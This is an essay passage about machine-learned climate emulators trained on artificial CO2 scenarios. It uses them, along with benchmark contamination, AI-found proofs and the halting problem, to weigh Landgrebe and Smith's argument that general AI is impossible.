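Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, therefore simulated worlds in which the two are unrelated. They ran SHiELD nine times for five years, warming the ocean surface by one degree a year. Every 30 days they also reset the carbon dioxide concentration to

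C = 2ⁿ × C₀

where n is a random number between −2 and 2, and C₀ is one, two or four times the 1997 level. Carbon dioxide could therefore rise or fall by as much as a factor of 16 overnight. This forces a network to learn the two effects separately, by the same logic as Schmidt's proposal to vary ocean temperatures almost at random.

The new emulator trained on 90 years of simulations, a third of them from these artificial worlds, while its predecessors had used 120 and about 132 years. When Clark and colleagues made the ocean 4 degrees warmer but kept carbon dioxide at historical levels, the new emulator's temperature response typically differed from SHiELD's by 0.22 degrees across the globe. In the same test, the older ACE2 had predicted cooling over land. The new emulator also predicted the right pace of warming after carbon dioxide quadrupled, and it reproduced the early decrease in sunlight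 reflected by clouds, although clouds are not among its variables.

The artificial simulations had included oceans up to 5 degrees warmer than usual, so the test combined conditions from training in a new way but did not go beyond them. The emulator still lacks inputs for methane and aerosols, the small airborne particles that can cool the climate. In one of four 1,000-year simulations, the simulated climate suddenly warmed by 1.6 degrees over about eight years, starting in year 506, for reasons the emulator's developers do not yet understand.

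With this remedy, the physics comes from the training data instead of the forecasting program, so the emulator copies SHiELD's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, including any errors in it.

### Small scales or missing causes

These failures seem to come mainly from how the emulators were trained, rather than from the absence of small scales. Clark and colleagues trained otherwise identical emulators with and without the artificial simulations. Both kinds represented the atmosphere on the same coarse grid, in eight layers and at six-hour intervals, so both lacked the same small scales. Only those trained on the artificial simulations responded accurately in the hardest tests. Hiding inputs during training also improved ACE's warming trend without adding any small-scale detail.

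Experiments with simple systems support this explanation. *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* (2026) describes an emulator that received only the 36 slow variables of a two-scale system but still reproduced the change in their average when the researchers applied a steady push. This can work because, as in a parameterization, the slow variables largely determine the average effect of the fast ones. But today's weather does not determine how much carbon dioxide a power station will emit, so a network cannot infer such an outside cause from the state of the atmosphere.

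Small-scale processes still affect whether a projection is right about the real Earth. SHiELD's grid spacing in these simulations was about 100 kilometres, so it relied on parameterizations for clouds. Clouds and turbulence are a dominant source of uncertainty in climate projections, and physics-based models give different estimates of how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide will cause. The average effect of small scales, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues think networks learn implicitly, may also change as the climate warms. An emulator trained on the historical record has no examples of that change, and one trained on SHiELD's output learns SHiELD's estimate of it.

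## What the weather record implies for in-principle arguments against general AI

Weather forecasts directly test only one step of Landgrebe and Smith's argument, the claim that nobody can model complex systems well enough. They test it only if the atmosphere is complex in Landgrebe and Smith's sense.

### Whether the atmosphere counts as complex

The atmosphere has several of their seven properties of a complex system, including chaos and a constant supply of energy. Its components also play different roles. For example, a speck of dust can start a droplet, while condensing water vapour releases the heat that powers a storm. But its laws and components hardly evolve. It is unclear whether the atmosphere is ergodic, because we have only one history of it, and carbon dioxide rose throughout the record.

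In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, Landgrebe and Smith group the climate with the human brain as natural systems that models can never fully capture. Rapaport quotes them calling turbulence "one of the very simplest sorts of complex systems". On this broad definition, the weather is a complex system, and forecasts refute the strongest version of their claim, that no predictive model can fit the data from such a system. Physics-based forecasts had already refuted it decades ago. Learned models also show that a useful model can come from past data.

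Landgrebe and Smith could instead limit the claim to systems with all seven marks, which is how Jonathan Simon interprets it in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* The atmosphere would then probably fall outside the claim, and forecasts would provide little evidence about minds. But this would weaken the case for the claim, because chaos, turbulence and a supply of energy could no longer count as sufficient reasons to expect models to fail. The atmosphere has all three, and forecasters model it usefully. The argument would depend mainly on the marks the atmosphere lacks or has only weakly, such as new kinds of behaviour and changing contexts.

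It would also be harder to show that the brain belongs in the narrower class. Simon cites studies suggesting that activity in the cortex is in some cases chaotic or weakly chaotic, but questions whether the brain is chaotic, rather than just close to chaos, when it is thinking well.

### How accurate a model has to be

Whether a model is adequate depends on the task. A good three-day forecast is adequate for deciding when to harvest hay, but no forecast is adequate for Simon's example of predicting whether a street will be dry at 3 p.m. a month from now. For general AI, the task is to deal with the human world about as well as people do.

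Human predictions do not set a very high standard. Simon makes this point with a dilemma for an argument he reconstructs from Landgrebe and Smith's work. The argument is that people cope with complex systems such as the weather, markets and one another, but a computer could do so only with adequate models of those systems. Since no such models exist, the conclusion is that human coping cannot be computation.

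Simon replies that the argument depends on what "cope" means. If it means doing as well as someone who had adequate models, people do not cope, because most investors fail to beat the market and voters sometimes elect con men. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, like a traveller who packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella, people do cope, but a computer can follow rules of thumb too, so it may not need adequate models either.

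Landgrebe and Smith accept that this argument is flawed but say it is not theirs. Simon's dilemma still matters for their own argument, because they define general AI by comparison with people. A machine that predicted the world as badly as people do could meet that definition if it also acted as sensibly on its predictions.

A machine can sometimes cope without predicting anything. Simon mentions the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weights spin with the engine. When it speeds up, they swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and the valve opens. This simple, predictable device handles changes in load that nobody forecast.

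Rapaport raises a similar objection about self-driving cars. The book says they need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof" and that complex surroundings make this unattainable. Human drivers do not offer such reliability either. Rapaport suggests comparing total serious accidents. If people caused 100 and machines caused 60 over the same distance, the machines would be safer, even if 15 of the 60 were of a kind no human driver would cause.

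Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They object that nobody knows how to emulate the mind at any level of exactness. This position is more defensible, but it changes the question from whether any possible model could be accurate enough to whether anyone now knows how to build one.

### Copying one brain or making another mind

Forecasters have to model a particular hurricane to find out which houses it will hit, but climate researchers can find out how often such storms form using simulated hurricanes that behave like real ones. Simon draws the same distinction for brains. It may be impossible to build a machine that would make every choice a particular person would make, because a slightly stronger connection between two neurons could change one decision and lead to a very different life. But general AI only has to be another system with human-level intelligence, which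 doesn't require replicating anyone.

The weather record shows that a learned model can generate realistic behaviour for a chaotic system even when it cannot predict the system's actual course. The climate emulator ACE2, for example, generates realistic tropical cyclones without reproducing the storms of any actual week.

Simon adds that a copy may differ noticeably from the original and still be the right kind of thing. The SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine, could not reproduce all of a human drummer's fine timing, but musicians made real music with it. Similarly, a machine might be intelligent without passing for human.

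Landgrebe and Smith could reply that imitating the output of a complex system does not create one, just as simulating a storm does not produce rain. Rapaport thinks cognition is different because it consists of processing information. A simulated calculation, for example, gives a real answer. We cannot tell from weather forecasts whether simulating intelligence would produce real intelligence.

Learned weather models bear on how closely a machine must follow the workings of whatever it imitates. Rapaport distinguishes simulating a system, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs, from emulating it, which means also going through the same internal steps. Learned weather models approximate the results of physics-based models, and sometimes improve on them, without going through the same steps, so they are a counterexample to any general rule that good output requires copying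 the mechanism. They are only indirect evidence about brains, because intelligence might be an exception.

Landgrebe and Smith also hold that a computer needs a mathematical model before it can imitate anything. Learned weather models do not contradict this, because a trained network is itself a mathematical model. Landgrebe and Smith call such networks "implicit mathematics", meaning equations produced by feeding data into a machine rather than by a mathematician's reasoning. Counting networks as models makes the requirement less demanding than it sounds, because engineers can obtain a model without understanding the system or being able to write down its laws.

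Reviewing the book in 2022, Walid Saba went further and argued that we can build things we cannot model. Saba's example is a program that rewrites itself as it runs. No general method can predict what every such program will do, but an ordinary computer can run them. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that the computer is still following fixed rules. That is true, but it means a system that follows fixed rules can be unpredictable in practice, and they had used predictability to distinguish "logic systems" from complex ones.

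### The reply that forecasts are only partial models

Landgrebe and Smith can reply that a weather forecast is only a partial model, and that they accept such models. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes independently supports their caution, arguing that models never fully specify natural systems, so their predictions carry uncertainties that we cannot fully specify either. Adding more processes can make a model more realistic, but it also makes it harder to know whether a test of the model is meaningful.

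Human thought also relies on partial models. Rapaport quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that a model has to ignore most of the world, because anyone who tried to take in everything would be unable to act. Rapaport also borrows the physicist Frank Wilczek's example of a hot-air balloonist, who needs to know how the gas behaves as a whole and would only be distracted by a list of what each atom is doing. If people act intelligently with partial models, having only partial models cannot by itself rule out intelligence in a machine.

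Landgrebe and Smith also argue that a partial model of the brain would fail because intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function. They point out that disease or intoxication can impair a person's thinking by disturbing only part of the brain. But damaging part of a system is different from leaving that part out of a model. Stopping every thunderstorm on Earth would soon change the large-scale winds, yet models that do not represent individual thunderstorms forecast those winds well because they include the storms' average effect. A model of the mind might be able to summarise molecular processes in the same way. The effects of disease and intoxication do not rule this out, though nobody has shown that it is possible.

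### The reply that models fail on anything new

A better defence for Landgrebe and Smith is that learned weather models fail roughly where they said trained models would. A network trained without strong hurricanes could not forecast Category 5 storms, and several climate emulators predicted that land would cool when the ocean warmed. Landgrebe and Smith equate intelligence with handling new situations, so a machine that is reliable only under familiar conditions would not be intelligent in their sense.

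Other forecasters have trouble with new conditions too. Physics-based models predicted that the record-breaking American cold front of December 2022 would move more slowly than it did. LSE's *Seeing through our models*, an announcement of a lecture by Leonard Smith, describes model flaws as much more damaging to forecasts than chaos. People can do even worse. Electronic Design's *Weather forecasting bests economic, seismic predictions* quotes Nate Silver on a November 2007 survey in which professional economists put the chance of an economic collapse as severe as the one that began a month later at less than 1 in 500.

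These examples show that failing on something new does not prove a lack of intelligence, but they don't show that people and networks fail equally often or equally badly. A person who has only driven on dry roads may misjudge the first icy bend but will usually slow down for the second. A weather network with fixed parameters would keep making the same mistake until someone retrained it.

Retraining sometimes works. Clark and colleagues corrected a climate emulator's response to carbon dioxide by training it on artificial climates. Landgrebe and Smith could object that the training data came from a physics-based model, so researchers needed a good model of the system before they could repair the network. Nobody has a comparable model of a society. They could also object that the researchers, not the network, noticed the problem and thought of the solution.

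Working on the weather does have the advantage described in the first objection. The second objection is about how people use a particular network, and would not apply to a machine that could detect its own errors and collect the data to correct them. Neither objection shows that such a machine is impossible, but the weather record contains no example of one.

### How language and society differ from the weather

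The atmosphere is an unusually good subject for machine learning. Its laws stay the same, instruments measure it all over the world, and a forecaster can score every forecast within days. Data are also plentiful. Peter Dueben of ECMWF says in Plus' *Can artificial intelligence help predict weather* that the centre's standard forecasts alone produce 100 terabytes a day. Comforting a friend has no equally clear score, and people may disagree for years about whether someone did it well.

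A weather forecast also doesn't change the weather, whereas predictions about people can change what people do. If an app tells 10,000 drivers that a side road is clear, the road will soon be full. Saba describes a similar problem with self-driving cars. Developers train the cars on traffic made up mostly of human drivers, but as self-driving cars become common, the traffic changes in response and the training data go out of date. No result from weather forecasting shows that a network can deal with changes it helps cause.

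In other ways, language is easier than the weather. A listener who does not understand a remark can ask what it meant, but a forecaster has no such way to fill in a missing measurement. Asking can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. If a request has eight equally likely meanings, three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one. A machine that can act can also run experiments, which helps it separate causes from correlations. Nobody can run such experiments on the real climate, but a program that writes software can change one line and test the effect.

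Speakers also try to make themselves understood. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith explain that people understand each other partly because they share background knowledge and because language narrows down what a speaker could mean. These features should help a machine that learns from what people have written.

A conversation also requires a much shorter prediction than a month-long weather forecast. A speaker needs a suitable reply now and can adjust after hearing the answer, much as the pinball player can nudge the ball after each bounce. Long-range plans are different, because a government that starts building a power station depends on its forecast of demand for decades.

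Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network for every possible conversation. With 100 sensible replies at each turn, a 20-turn conversation could indeed go 10^40 ways. But networks learned to forecast the weather without a near-identical past case for each day, and children learn to talk after hearing a tiny fraction of all possible conversations.

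The number of possible conversations does not prove that machines cannot hold them. Changes in language and society are a separate and more serious problem. A network may learn well how people spoke last year and still misjudge a new political movement or a joke that depends on this morning's news. How serious this is depends on how quickly the machine can take in new information, which developers can measure.

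### Benchmark scores and contamination

Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence that AI is becoming more general. Much of that evidence consists of scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. In their October 2026 paper, they attribute high scores largely to contamination, meaning that the test problems or their answers were in the training data. For example, a model that has memorised the answers to half the problems and can solve 40% of the rest will score 70%, but it would score only 40% on new problems of the same difficulty.

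Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from public software projects. A model has to fix each problem, and the project's own tests determine whether it succeeded. The best models scored close to 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting this score, after its researchers found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

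OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, which makes a model look worse than it is, so the two kinds of flaw push the score in opposite directions. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the score was unreliable, but the audit does not show that it was too high overall.

Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, compared with more than 70% for similar models on the older test. They acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder, which accounts for part of the difference. They add that models have continued to improve on tests designed to prevent contamination, though by less, and that flawed benchmarks do not prove general AI impossible.

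Landgrebe and Smith propose a better kind of test, which would use constantly renewed data that nobody could have included in the training. They predict that machines will fail such tests because they cannot cope with sequences missing from their training data. Live weather forecasting already meets most of these conditions, since each day brings new weather that no model was trained on, and learned models do well on it. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that tomorrow's weather is usually similar to weather in the record, and the poorer results for extreme storms would support them. But in that case machines can handle some new sequences, and Landgrebe and Smith need to say how different from the training data a sequence has to be before machines fail.

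### New proofs of old problems

Mathematics provides a stronger test, because a model cannot have memorised the solution to an unsolved problem. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and in either case there was no published solution for a model to copy.

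In November an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain kinds of problem. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, wrote that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it, and that Lean, a program that checks every logical step, had certified it.

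Contamination in the ordinary sense cannot explain these results. They also contradict the prediction, taken literally, that machines cannot cope with sequences missing from their training data, since a new proof is such a sequence.

Landgrebe and Smith could class mathematics as a rule-bound domain, as they do the game of Go. A proof is correct if every step follows the rules, and a checker can give the machine a definite answer millions of times. In 2023 they pointed out that computers had long been able to prove theorems mechanically, and that nobody took this to mean the computers understood the formulas.

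A computer can in principle find any proof in a standard logical system by trying every sequence of symbols in turn, but in practice the search would take far too long. With 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 10^170 sequences 100 symbols long, and proofs of major theorems are far longer. The rules determine whether a proof is correct but give little help in finding it. An AI that solves a famous problem has to choose promising approaches from a vast number of useless ones, which is part of what people normally mean by intelligence in a mathematician.

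The reply is more convincing as a point about generality. Solving a problem with a definite answer does not show that a machine could look after children in a playground, where the situation keeps changing and nobody can check each action in advance. The Navier–Stokes proof also does not help anyone predict the next gust of wind, because it concerns what the equations allow, not what the air over a particular town will do. The proofs are strong evidence that machines can produce something new, but weaker evidence that they can do so in every part of life.

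In a less orderly domain, Barry Smith predicts that it will be impossible to create a machine that can beat people at poker if the players can see one another (*Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This is easier to test than a claim about general intelligence, but it may not test what Smith intends. A machine could win by playing the cards and bets well, without reading anyone's face, and the other players would have no face to read. A better test would compare the same machine's results with and without a view of its opponents, to see whether it can learn anything useful from their expressions.

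### Limits on prediction, limits on methods and impossibility

The butterfly effect, like the limit on predicting pinball, restricts prediction by people as much as by machines, so it cannot show that machines will always be less capable than people. It does count against stories in which a superintelligent machine foresees everything.

The failures on extreme storms and warmer climates show limits of particular methods, and several of them shrank when researchers changed the training data or the kind of model. Such limits can last a long time, and some may be permanent, but establishing that takes further evidence, because the failure of one method is weak evidence about methods that work differently. For example, searching for similar past weather failed for global forecasts, but neural networks succeeded with the same kind of records.

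The claim that general AI is impossible is much stronger, because it covers every method that anyone could ever invent. Mathematicians do sometimes prove claims of this kind. For example, they have proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose that a program H could do this. We could then use H to write another program, D, which reads the text of a program and runs H to predict whether that program would stop if it were given its own text as input. D runs forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D, so no program can solve the halting problem.

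Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof like this for general AI. He says their claim that we cannot model complex systems could mean either that no known mathematics can do it or that no mathematics ever could. They assert the second, but their survey of existing methods supports only the first. They accept that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out a breakthrough large enough to matter. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

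The lack of a proof that general AI is impossible does not mean that it is possible. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly ask for a convincing account of how a machine would handle situations unlike any it has encountered, and success with the weather does not provide one. But the lack of such an account does not establish their claim that general AI is impossible.

Even a proof that general AI is impossible would not establish that AI is safe. Fjelland accepts that general AI is impossible but still expects computers to do harm, partly because people stop using skills they hand over to machines. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a sandbank after its satellite antenna shifted out of position. The crew trusted the faulty readings for about thirty hours, and an officer failed to report that the ship had not passed an expected buoy. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer suggests that the argument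 from complexity may apply better to safety than to intelligence. People often build things they do not fully understand, so if intelligent machines are too complex to model, we may still be able to build them but not to guarantee what they will do.
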